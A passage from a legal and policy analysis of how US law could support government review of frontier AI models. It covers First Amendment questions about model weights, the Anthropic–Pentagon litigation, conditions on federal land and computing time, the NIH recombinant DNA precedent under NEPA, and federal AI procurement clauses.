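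Courts sometimes uphold restrictions on protected speech. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order was aimed at what the program did.

### Are model weights speech?

A trained model consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that a computer uses to turn a prompt into an answer. Rozenshtein argues that weights are not speech in the way source code can be. Programmers read source code, but even experts can't understand weights by reading them, and people share weights for machines to run. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr to show why *Junger* can't mean that everything informative is speech. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech. *Securing the Weights*, a more recent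 paper by Trevino and Nikolich (2026), also concludes that weights should not receive First Amendment protection.

Paradis disagrees in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He argues that weights are data and that the instructions are in the separate algorithms that operate on them. In his view, the weights represent a huge collection of human writing, which the developer selects using editorial judgment. He argues that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's selection of other people's posts as expressive. He responds to the objection that nobody can read weights by saying that nobody can read the numbers in a digital photograph either.

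The photograph is a good counterexample to the claim that speech must be readable in its raw form. But software turns a photograph's numbers back into the one picture somebody chose to share, whereas a model can produce endless texts, including ones its developer tried to prevent. The editorial argument also seems much stronger against some rules than others. A developer would have a strong case if officials held back its model because they thought it was "too woke", a possibility that worries the Cato Institute, since they would be punishing a viewpoint. Officials who tested whether the model could break into a power company's network would be regulating something it can do. The designer of a review can therefore reduce the constitutional risk by fixing the list of dangers in advance and leaving opinions off it.

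No court has resolved whether a model's output is speech. Lyons (2026) reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the first court to consider the question was "not prepared" to decide it at an early stage, and the case then settled.

The legal status of weights matters most when a developer wants to publish them for anyone to download. Many leading developers instead keep their weights private and let customers use the model over the internet. A ban would then restrict customers' access to a tool for reading and writing, regardless of the weights' status. Rozenshtein accepts that such a ban could violate users' rights, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because nobody reads its machine code.

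### Why the government might still win

If a court decides that releasing a model is speech, and the rule targets the speech itself, the government must pass strict scrutiny by showing that the rule is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Paradis concedes that the government sometimes passes this test in national security cases. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), for example, the Supreme Court let Congress criminalise even peaceful legal training for designated terrorist groups, and it gave considerable weight to the government's view of the danger. Under that precedent, a review confined to serious help with biological weapons would have a decent chance of surviving, but a general inquiry into whether a model is good for society would not.

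If a court instead thinks the rule concerns what the model does, it applies a more lenient test. Under that test, the government must have a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the rule must burden speech no more than necessary to serve that interest.

Defenders of a review can also argue that a duty to inform the government restrains a developer less than a ban does. This argument is convincing if the developer can file a study and still release its model on schedule, but less so if it must wait for the agency to finish reading. A 90-day wait delays the release by 90 days even if no official ever refuses permission. A disclosure duty can also violate the First Amendment by forcing a company to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that state laws requiring AI firms to disclose information may be vulnerable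 on this ground, and identify California as an early test.

Courts have been relatively tolerant of rules that make businesses disclose plain facts about their products. Requiring test results is therefore easier to defend than requiring an essay on the model's likely effects on society, although the essay is closer to what NEPA requires of agencies. A confidential report is probably also easier to defend than one the company must publish under its own name, but confidentiality would remove the public comment that makes NEPA reviews useful to outsiders.

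### Conditions on money and contracts

The Constitution limits the review that the government can attach to a federal grant, even though a developer can refuse the money. The Supreme Court applied such a limit in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress had offered money to organisations fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, but only if they adopted a policy opposing prostitution. Some of them worked with prostitutes and feared that adopting the policy would make their work harder. The Court held that the government may decide what its programme will pay for, but may not use the money to control a recipient's speech outside the programme. Lawyers call this the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions.

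If the government pays to train a model, it can ask for a study of that model. An entity-wide condition, which would also require the company to submit every model it trains with private money, is harder to justify. If the condition forced the company to endorse an official view of AI safety, or to stay silent about its own research, it would almost certainly be invalid.

It is less clear whether a funding condition that requires testing would be lawful. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court upheld a law that could cost an entire university certain federal funds if only its law school shut out military recruiters. The condition reached well beyond the law school, but it regulated conduct, and Congress could have imposed the requirement directly. A condition requiring a grant recipient to test all its models could survive for the same reason if releasing a model is conduct. The dispute over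 whether releasing weights is speech or conduct therefore matters for grants as well as bans.

Congress wrote the conditions in both cases. An agency that writes its own condition must first show that its statute permits it to do so. A developer might also be able to take the money through a separate subsidiary and keep its private models in the parent company. The Court said that affiliates could not solve the problem in the 2013 case, because the organisation receiving the money still had to profess the government's belief as its own. A testing duty doesn't require the recipient to profess a belief, so using a subsidiary could be a practical way to limit the duty.

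Two rulings on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon show how hard it can be to tell a contract term from a punishment for speech. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models, but the company refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The government then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which excluded it from defence work.

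On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld one of these designations. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Judge Katsas's finding that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy, but that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. The department had included Anthropic in a $200 million contract despite years of it, and acted only after the company rejected a term the department considered essential. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the statute to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to deal with an American company that openly restricts its product.

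A month earlier, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had ruled for Anthropic on a wider set of measures, including a ban on defence contractors doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she held that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them. She acknowledged that officials deserve deference on national security, but their conduct undermined their explanation. Shortly before calling Anthropic a risk, the defence secretary had threatened to declare it essential to national security and compel its services.

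The rulings conflict on why the government acted, and they concern different statutes. But Lin also accepted that the department may choose its AI suppliers. The government's legal position is fairly strong if it declines to buy a model until it has read a study, and much weaker if it uses the purchase to control the developer's business with everyone else. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear its case, so the more permissive ruling may not last.

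### Who can sue and what a court can review

A developer ordered to withhold a model can sue because it has a clear injury. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, quotes the AI policy writer Dean Ball asking who else could bring a First Amendment case. A paying customer is the most promising candidate. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Anthropic's Fable model, sued over the June export letter, claiming a contractual right to use the model. It told the court that the letter had caused "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Someone who might one day have used the model has a weaker claim, because the Supreme Court said in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) that people who complain of losing access to speech need a concrete connection to the speaker.

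Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped its case once the government restored access, so no court decided whether the letter was lawful. Other export cases have ended similarly. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed a company's appeal over arms export licences after the State Department agreed to process its applications again. The Second Circuit (2020) dismissed a free speech challenge to arms export licensing because the plaintiff no longer risked injury. The government can't always end a case by backing down, particularly if it might repeat the conduct, but a plaintiff that has its product back may see little reason to keep paying lawyers.

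People who want a stricter review have less legal recourse than the companies. Congress imposed the duties in NEPA, whereas executive orders usually state that they create no right enforceable in court. If an agency skipped or carelessly conducted a review required only by such an order, the public would probably have no remedy.

When a developer sues, the Administrative Procedure Act normally lets a court check whether the agency stayed within its statute, followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons. But the president is not an "agency" under the Act, although a court can stop the officials who carry out his orders. If a company is formally free to refuse a request, the request may not count as a final decision that anyone can challenge. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from this kind of court review.

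Where the Administrative Procedure Act applies, the government must give the court the record behind its decision, so a company can challenge an AI restriction even if the reasons were never published. In the California case, the government's whole rationale came from a four-page memorandum dated after two of the three actions it was meant to justify, and Lin ruled that the designation was arbitrary. The Cato Institute complains that a company has no way to challenge a restriction if the government need not publish its reasons, and this complaint has more force for export orders. A developer could still raise a constitutional claim against an export order or argue that officials acted entirely outside their powers. Courts rarely accept the second argument, and even Lin ruled against Anthropic on it.

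A good claim can also fail because the plaintiff chose the wrong court. The two small businesses in *Learning Resources* persuaded a federal judge in Washington that the tariffs were unlawful, but the Supreme Court ordered their case dismissed because only the Court of International Trade could hear it. A parallel case in that court succeeded. Anthropic had to sue in two courts at once because Congress sends challenges under one of the supply chain statutes directly to the D.C. Circuit, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains.

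The slow pace of litigation favours the government. In April the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued because it was unwilling to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during an armed conflict. Even on an expedited schedule, the court took more than six months to rule. A developer facing a similar delay to a new model might prefer submitting to a legally doubtful review over winning a lawsuit after its competitors have caught up.

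## Federal land, computing time and research money

Some AI developers want federal land for a data centre, time on a federal supercomputer or a federal research grant. Officials can refuse all three, so they can also set conditions for granting them. Of the possible triggers for review, these are the closest to the ones NEPA already uses, since agencies have long had to study the environmental effects of what they lease and fund. President Biden's administration tried to make AI model testing a condition of leases in 2025, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) used research money to control a whole field of genetic engineering in the 1970s.

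### Two orders on federal sites

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. It told the Defense and Energy Departments to each look for at least three sites they could lease to companies for "frontier AI data centers", meaning ones that could develop a model near or beyond the state of the art. Winning companies would aim to run at full capacity by the end of 2027, and would pay the market value of the land and the cost of the environmental reviews.

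The order also told the departments to include terms about AI models in the leases, as far as their legal powers allowed. Companies on the site had to follow federal security standards for their property, including model weights. The data centre's owners or operators had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, which was then the Commerce Department's testing body, to help it evaluate models for national security and other significant risks. They also had to work with the government on recurring assessments of the models' security implications.

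The testing term was unusually broad for a lease. It covered any model "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site", so a company that trained its model on private land and only served customers from the federal site would also have had to cooperate.

But the lease terms gave the government no power to delay or block a model that tested badly, and they required neither a published study nor a comparison of alternatives. They also bound the data centre's owner or operator, who might not be the developer. If a property company signs the lease and rents the building to an AI developer, it can't hand over the developer's model for testing unless the rental contract allows it. To avoid this problem, the government would need a flow-down clause, a term that the leaseholder must also impose on its customers.

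President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, and replaced it with *Executive Order 14318* (2025), which also offers federal land for data centres but has no provisions on security or testing for models. The new order mostly aims to speed up permitting. It tells agencies to find or create categorical exclusions that would spare data centres a full NEPA review, offers large projects an expedited permitting schedule, and asks the Army to consider a standard Corps of Engineers permit for them.

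The order also limits when federal aid brings a data centre under NEPA. The Act already excludes loans and other aid if the agency has too little control over how the recipient uses the money. Trump's order adds a presumption that aid of less than 50 per cent of total project costs does not amount to substantial federal control and responsibility. The government could contribute $49 billion to a $100 billion project and still presume that its aid did not require a review.

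The 50 per cent presumption applies only to financial assistance, so a data centre that takes no federal money but needs a lease or a Corps permit gains nothing from it. An agency could also have real control over a project while paying for only a fifth of it, for instance by approving the design. Most importantly, the figure doesn't appear in the Act. A court would interpret the Act for itself under *Loper Bright*, and an executive order can't change what Congress wrote.

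The presumption also gives developers a reason to resist a demanding model review, even if they don't mind the testing. The more conditions an agency attaches to a data centre grant, the harder it is for the agency to claim that it has no control over the project. Adding such a review might therefore bring the building under NEPA as well.

A later president could probably restore Biden's lease terms for new tenants. The Energy Department relies on the Hall Amendment for its planned leases at two former uranium plants, as the Department of Energy's *CX-270875* (2025) records for a site in Ohio. This law lets the energy secretary lease land at closed or reconfigured sites on terms the secretary thinks will promote national security or the public interest. A requirement to test whether a tenant's model could help with weapons fits that standard fairly well. Adding such a requirement to existing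 leases would be harder, because the government would normally need the tenant's consent.

### A data centre at a former uranium plant

The Energy Department listed 16 possible sites in April 2025 and announced in July that it had chosen four to develop first. It has since stopped considering the private proposals it requested for its Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, according to Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, it has picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease, but MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* notes that permits and safety and security reviews must come before a final award.

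For example, the investment firm Brookfield plans to build a $100 billion data centre on the department's site at Paducah, Kentucky, on the grounds of a plant that enriched uranium until 2013. A power company will build gas turbines and batteries to supply it. Brookfield was still discussing the space with possible customers in July 2026, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). One of those customers could be a frontier developer that wants to train its next model there.

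The federal action is the lease of about 785 acres at Paducah planned by the Department of Energy (2026), which can decide whether to lease the land and on what terms. A full environmental study of the data centre would cover the cooling system's water use, the gas turbines' emissions, noise for neighbours, wildlife, and the large plume of contaminated groundwater already under the site. It could also cover jobs, estimated at about 8,000 in construction and 600 afterwards in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026).

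The study would almost certainly not discuss whether the developer's model could help someone build a weapon. When the department signs the lease, it may not know who will use the building, and the model won't exist yet. The building could also house many generations of models. Brookfield expects to spend only about 30 per cent of the $100 billion on building the data centre and its power supply, and the rest on equipment such as servers and chips. The developer could replace that equipment several times without asking for more land.

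A court would probably say that the federal land lease didn't cause the model's dangers in the sense NEPA requires, because the developer could train the same model on private land if the lease were refused. The electricity use and noise are different because they come from this building at this site.

Biden's order also separated environmental review from model evaluation. It told the Defense Department to lead a broad NEPA review of the environmental effects of building and operating AI data centres. The administration also wanted to test models on federal land, but it provided for this by contract, through the leases.

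The building may not get a long NEPA study either. The Energy Department used a categorical exclusion for a 189-acre lease at another former uranium plant, Portsmouth in Ohio. The department's *CX-270956* (2026) reports that a company called Pike County Portsmouth DC has since leased about that much land there for AI and cloud data centres.

A much larger data centre on the Portsmouth site will get a NEPA review, but for a different reason. SB Energy, an affiliate of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, expects to need an Army Corps permit for the project's effects on the site, and the project's *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center* gives this permit process as the source of the review. The notice also mentions a separate wildlife consultation about bats. Although the government owns the land, the review comes from the same kind of permit that the developers of Festival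 Ranch needed on private land in Arizona. SoftBank has a data centre partnership with OpenAI, but AP's *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants for former Ohio uranium* (2026) names no customer for this building.

NEPA can still stop a data centre on public land. In June 2026 the Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management approved one on 88.5 acres near Boulder City, Nevada, beside an existing solar plant. The bureau cited Trump's order in its announcement, *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center*. An administrative court inside the department then temporarily revoked the approval (Solis 2026, *Judge halts data center construction on public land*). The judge thought the bureau had probably been wrong to treat the data centre as "substantially the same" as the solar project in its NEPA analysis. A better analysis would give the public more information about the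 building, but it wouldn't test any AI model.

The Boulder City delay also shows why leasing federal land is a weak way to trigger model review. The Department of Energy promotes its Portsmouth site partly by saying that leasing federal land "helps fast-track development". If a model review delayed the lease by a year, a developer in a hurry could choose private land instead. Testing after the data centre opens would cause less delay, but the lease would need to specify what the government could do if the results were bad.

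### Time on government computers

Granting computing time connects an agency more directly to a model than providing land does, because the agency may know what a researcher wants to train before it grants the hours. The Energy Department's national laboratories own some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. INCITE, the department's main competition for time on the largest machines at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories, allocates up to 60 per cent of the available hours. Researchers from universities, government and companies can apply each year. Outside scientists judge the importance of the research, and specialists check whether the software can use the machine well.

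Successful applicants must accept a user agreement. They generally pay nothing if they intend to publish their results, but companies that want to keep their results private pay the full cost. Other terms cover inventions, computer security and export rules. These terms are meant to protect the laboratory and share the benefits of the research, not to determine whether the resulting model should be released.

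The National AI Research Resource serves people with less access to computing. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot version in January 2024 with other agencies and private partners. Researchers and teachers in the United States can submit proposals for time on public machines or credits for commercial services. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia take part as donors, so a condition on users would fall mostly on universities and non-profit groups.

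President Trump launched a more ambitious programme, the Genesis Mission, in November 2025. His order directs the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one research platform. It also calls for rules on intellectual property and trade secrets, and for security standards and vetting for outside users. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

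These agreements give the government a relationship with the leading developers but little bargaining power over their computing, because the companies mainly bring technology that the laboratories want. OpenAI had already put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos in 2025. A developer asked to submit all its private models for review could threaten to withdraw its help.

Frontier developers also have far more computing power of their own. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that companies owned about 80 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had tracked, up from 40 per cent in 2019. It also estimated that El Capitan, the fastest government machine, had less than a quarter of the performance of xAI's Colossus. Public computing time could help a company with a scientific project, but it could not replace the company's own data centres.

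A condition on computing time could still be useful for specialised models. Someone can train a model to design proteins or analyse viruses with much less computing power than a frontier model needs, and it might be dangerous in that field. The application for time would be a convenient trigger for review. The agency could ask a few questions about every project, then require a full study for those that raise serious concerns. It already rejects many applications for scientific reasons, so refusing a dangerous one wouldn't require a new licensing system.

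The agency would need to review the project in two stages, since nobody can test a model before it exists. It could approve the training plan first and require a second decision before the researchers publish the weights. Without that second decision, the researchers could comply with every term in the application and still release a model much more capable than expected.

Scientific data may eventually give the government more influence than computing time does. The national laboratories have experimental records that a developer can't simply buy, and the Genesis Mission is meant to make some of them available for AI. A developer that wanted those records might accept a review of any model trained on them, but it would be much less willing to accept one of everything else it builds.

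### How research money controlled genetic engineering

The best precedent for such a wider condition comes from biology. In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. The technique, called recombinant DNA, raised hopes of new medicines, but some researchers feared that a modified organism might escape and spread disease. In 1974 a group of leading biologists called for a pause on certain experiments, and the following year scientists met in Asilomar, California, to discuss the risks.

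The NIH, the government's main funder of medical research, issued guidelines for genetic experiments in June 1976. The guidelines required stricter laboratory precautions for more dangerous experiments and banned a few types, including the deliberate release of a modified organism into the environment. The NIH had no general power to license genetic experiments, but it could decide which ones to fund.

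At first the guidelines governed only research that NIH funded. In 1978 NIH extended them to all recombinant DNA research at any institution that received NIH support for such research. This condition was entity-wide, so a university with one NIH-supported recombinant DNA project also had to follow the guidelines in recombinant DNA projects paid for by a charity or a company. An institution that received NIH money only for other work, such as a survey of heart disease, was not covered.

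Each institution had to set up a biosafety committee with some outside members. The committee could approve many experiments itself, but the most worrying ones also needed permission from the NIH director, who took advice from a national committee. This was a little like NEPA, which has a short review for ordinary cases and a more demanding one for serious cases. But an institution had to accept an NIH refusal if it wanted to keep its funding.

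NIH could punish a breach by stopping funding for the experiment or for the institution's other recombinant DNA research. It could also require the institution to get approval for every such project. In 1980, Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the necessary approval, and NIH withdrew some of his research grants.

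Private companies that took no NIH money had no duty to follow the guidelines, but many followed them anyway. In 1980 NIH added a procedure that let companies submit their plans voluntarily and protected their trade secrets. Congress had considered several bills to regulate the research, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, had made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city. A company that ignored them could expect political trouble, and might look careless in court if someone got hurt.

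The companies' cooperation is encouraging for anyone who wants a similar arrangement for AI, but it was not purely voluntary restraint. The guidelines were a ready-made standard, and the alternative might have been a stricter law. NIH also relaxed many of its restrictions as scientists gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen. Keeping the companies' cooperation would have been harder if the rules had become stricter each year.

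### How NEPA applied to NIH approvals

NIH gradually replaced its ban on deliberate releases with case-by-case approval. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to protect crops from frost. Some bacteria on leaves help ice crystals form, so the two had removed the gene responsible and planned to spray the modified bacteria on a field in northern California. They needed NIH's permission because the university received NIH money for recombinant DNA research.

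NIH approved the experiment in 1983 without preparing a formal environmental assessment. The Foundation on Economic Trends, a group led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued. A federal judge halted the experiment in 1984 and barred NIH from approving other deliberate releases. NIH appealed, arguing that its expert committee had already considered the risks.

In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the experiment had to wait until NIH had done a proper assessment. NIH had addressed the danger of the bacteria spreading with little more than a brief assurance that few would travel and that natural conditions would limit their survival. The court did not require a full impact statement, and it lifted the broader ban on other approvals. It told NIH to consider whether the whole programme needed a study but left that decision to the agency.

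*Heckler* is a useful precedent because NEPA applied to a permission that NIH had created through a funding condition. If NIH had only told universities to follow a written standard, there might have been no federal decision about the Berkeley experiment. But the university had to ask a federal official for permission, and a court could review the official's decision. Anyone designing an AI funding condition has to choose between requiring this kind of approval and letting recipients certify their own compliance, which would be quicker but would give outsiders much less to challenge.

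The case doesn't show that NEPA would cover approval of an AI model. Lindow and Panopoulos planned to release bacteria in a field, where the organisms might reproduce and spread, so the connection to the physical environment was obvious. An AI agency that copied NIH's approval system would still face the arguments about human choice and physical harm that arise under *Metropolitan Edison* and *Seven County*.

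*Heckler* also did not settle whether NEPA requires a review when a private company submits its plan voluntarily. The university needed NIH's approval, whereas such a company only wants its opinion. A court would probably refuse to treat that opinion as a final federal action, because the company could legally proceed even if NIH said no. The argument for review is that NIH studies the same risks in both cases and the company will probably follow its advice.

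Advanced Genetic Sciences, a California company, eventually needed a permit to test similar frost-resistant bacteria from the Environmental Protection Agency, which regulated the bacteria as a pesticide. The agency suspended the permit in 1986 after learning that the company had injected the bacteria into trees on its own roof without permission. Its power to do so came from its authority over pesticides, not from NIH money or voluntary cooperation. By then the White House was dividing oversight of biotechnology products among agencies with their own statutory authority, because the technology had moved from research into business.

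The NIH guidelines came when universities dominated recombinant DNA research and needed government grants. Frontier AI development has already moved to private companies, so a similar condition on AI funding today would come after those companies had built their own laboratories and found paying customers.

### When the government is developing the technology

An older case suggests that a NEPA review could also cover a federal technology programme as a whole. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission was developing a breeder reactor, which can produce more fuel than it uses. The commission was spending more than $100 million a year and hoped electricity companies would eventually build many of these reactors. It was willing to write an environmental statement for each reactor, but thought it was too early to study the entire programme.

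In *Scientists' Institute for Public Information v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), the D.C. Circuit held that the commission couldn't wait until someone applied to build a commercial reactor before studying the technology's environmental effects. By then, research spending could have committed the country to the technology, and the commission might have abandoned the alternatives. The court considered how soon the reactors might become practical, how much the commission already knew about their effects, how severe those effects could be, and whether continued spending would close off other options. The commission had already made predictions about future reactors, so the court said it couldn't dismiss a study of them as a "crystal ball inquiry".

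That reasoning seems to fit AI well, because money spent on one approach can make others less likely. But the Supreme Court limited it in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), a case about coal mining in the northern Great Plains. The Court held that an agency must prepare a statement when it makes an actual proposal, and rejected a similar balancing test for requiring one earlier. A plaintiff now has to identify the federal programme and the proposal, not just show that a technology is developing quickly.

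The plaintiff must also show that there is a single programme to study. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Lyng* (1987), the D.C. Circuit refused to require a broad statement on the Agriculture Department's research into more productive farm animals, because it did not accept that the department's many different projects formed a single programme.

The Genesis Mission is easier to describe as a programme because it has a presidential order, a lead department and a shared platform. If the Energy Department proposes a set of new machines and power supplies for it, someone could argue that the department should study their combined environmental effects. That study wouldn't cover a private developer's separate model, even if the developer had an agreement with the department. The breeder reactor depended on federal research money to become a commercial product, whereas private companies are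 already paying for most frontier AI.

### Designing a condition for AI research money

A modern version of the NIH condition could require any institution that receives federal money for AI research to get approval before releasing a model above a certain level of capability, no matter who paid for the model. Bullock and colleagues suggest conditions of this type, including ones that would stop recipients from releasing a large model until government or independent experts certified that doing so was safe.

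Such a condition on grants would be legally safest if it came from Congress, which has the constitutional power to spend. Bullock and colleagues think an executive order is a less certain basis, although agencies often have substantial discretion over grants.

Agencies could take a gentler approach under existing law. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal spending, writes the general grant rules. Center for American Progress' *The White House* proposes adding AI risk to the factors agencies consider when evaluating applicants, if the grant's statute permits it. Agencies could publish the results with the awards. The proposal mostly concerns how recipients use AI, so it would need extra rules for those that develop models. But it would let officials question applicants before paying them any money.

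A grant condition can also influence companies that receive no grant, by limiting which suppliers the recipient may use. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which someone could misuse to make a pathogen. Researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. A supplier could refuse to screen orders, but it would lose those researchers' business. President Trump ordered a replacement for the framework in May 2025.

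An AI version could require grant recipients to buy services only from developers that had submitted their models for review. This would affect companies that had never applied for a research grant but wanted universities as customers. Bullock and colleagues think that a broader rule, barring recipients from contracting with companies that break the conditions, would be novel and aggressive but would probably survive in court. They wrote that before Judge Lin ruled against the government's attempt to stop defence contractors from doing business with Anthropic. Her ruling concerned retaliation for speech, so it doesn't rule out a neutral condition. Still, an agency would be safer if it limited the rule to purchases made with grant money.

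The main problem with these designs is that the developers with the most powerful models need the money least. In 2025 the National Science Foundation committed $75 million to an open AI project led by Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, and Nvidia contributed another $77 million. An entity-wide condition could cover every model Ai2 makes, but Ai2 already publishes its weights, training data and code. Competitors that keep theirs secret would be unaffected if they had never taken a grant, and a large company that had taken one could avoid the condition by giving it up.

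## Government purchases of AI models

A developer that never applies for a grant may still want to sell its models to the government. An agency can turn down a product without any licensing power, so it can insist on reading a study of a model before it pays. Awarding a contract, or delivering a new model under an existing one, would then trigger the review. Federal purchasing rules for AI became much more detailed in 2026, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how much pressure a government customer can apply. But officials did not use the rules or the dispute to find out whether a private model was too dangerous to release.

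### From a presidential order to a contract clause

The president's power over federal purchasing comes from a 1949 law, usually called the Procurement Act, that lets the president prescribe "policies and directives" for it. The law's stated purpose is an "economical and efficient" system. A president who wanted model reviews would sign an executive order directing agencies to require them in their contracts. The officials who maintain the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, would then write the clause and decide which contracts need it.

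Bullock and colleagues point out that the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) already requires suppliers of refrigerators and air conditioners to track and report chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They suggest using a similar clause for their proposed ban on releasing uncertified models.

A recent order on a different subject shows how quickly the government can change its contract terms. On March 26, 2026, President Trump issued *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (White House, 2026), which targeted what he called racially discriminatory diversity programmes at federal contractors. The order set the exact wording of a contract clause and gave agencies 30 days to start using it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, began putting the clause in new contracts on April 27 and gave its staff until July 24 to add it to existing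 ones. If a contractor refused, the contracting officer had to consider ending the contract, according to GSA's *Supplement to the FAR Class Deviations* (2026).

GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from the published regulation that can take effect before any public comment. GSA added it while the administration was overhauling the FAR to remove language that no statute requires, so a general preference for shorter contracts is not much of an obstacle to a president who wants to add a contract requirement.

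Most of the diversity clause would work for AI with a change of subject. Contractors must open their books, records and accounts so that officials can check compliance, and an AI version could add test results and training records. The clause must also be included in subcontracts at every tier. Under a similar flow-down clause for AI, a consulting firm selling an agency an assistant built on another company's model would have to get the model's developer to accept the review too, or find a different model.

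An agency can also require bidders to certify that they comply before it awards the contract. An AI company might have to sign a statement that it has submitted every covered model for review and left out no test results. If it knowingly lied and then billed the government, it could be liable under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. The company would owe up to three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. The government could also debar the company, excluding it from federal contracts, usually for up to three years.

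The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. This could be important for model reviews, because a company's own employees may be the only people who know that it hid an alarming test result.

A false statement can create liability under the Act only if it was "material", meaning it could influence the government's decision to pay. The diversity clause makes contractors acknowledge in advance that compliance is material, but the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that such a label does not by itself prove materiality. If an agency kept paying for a model after learning that the study was incomplete, the developer would have a good defence.

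It would also be hard to prove that a developer's forecast of a model's dangers was knowingly false, since honest experts disagree so much about those dangers. A certificate is much easier to enforce if it covers facts, such as which tests the company ran, what the results were and which models it withheld.

The diversity clause applies "in connection with the performance of work under this contract". If an AI clause began with the same words, a developer would argue that it covered only the model the government was buying. A condition covering the developer's whole organization would need broader wording and would be harder to defend in court.

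### What federal AI buyers ask for in 2026

The Office of Management and Budget sets the general policy. Its memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, comes closest to NEPA in form. Before an agency uses AI for a "high-impact" purpose, such as deciding who gets a benefit, it must test the system and write an impact assessment. But the agency studies only its own use, so an assessment of a chatbot that helps process disability claims would cover wrongful denials but probably not whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid.

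A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, tells agencies to protect their data, avoid depending on a single supplier and favour American AI. In December 2025 the office added M-26-04 to carry out President Trump's order against "woke AI". The order requires the large language models (LLMs) that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies ask suppliers for documents such as an acceptable use policy and a model card (a short description of a model and its test results). The order tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

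GSA has gone furthest in turning these policies into contract terms. It released a first draft of an AI clause in March 2026, shortly after the administration's break with Anthropic. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls the draft the most comprehensive attempt yet to define contractors' obligations when they supply AI to the government. The draft would have given the government a licence to use a supplier's AI for any lawful purpose, but GSA dropped the licence in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

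The General Services Administration's final rule on buying large language models (LLMs) took effect on October 19, 2026. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, it applies only if the LLM is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. It does not cover a contractor that uses a chatbot only for its own office work.

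One sentence in the clause covers how the model is made, requiring the contractor to use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the LLM to give accurate and objective answers to factual questions and to admit uncertainty. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* also reports that the government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". Officials could plausibly rely on that last phrase to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks or weapons.

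Contractors must also find out, as far as due diligence allows, whether anyone has modified the model at the request of a foreign government, and disclose any such changes, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

But the government has little power under this clause to act on what it learns. It can suspend its use of the model at any time, but the developer can keep selling it to everyone else. If GSA ends an order because the contractor broke the rules, it can charge the contractor for removing the system, but only up to 25 per cent of the order's value.

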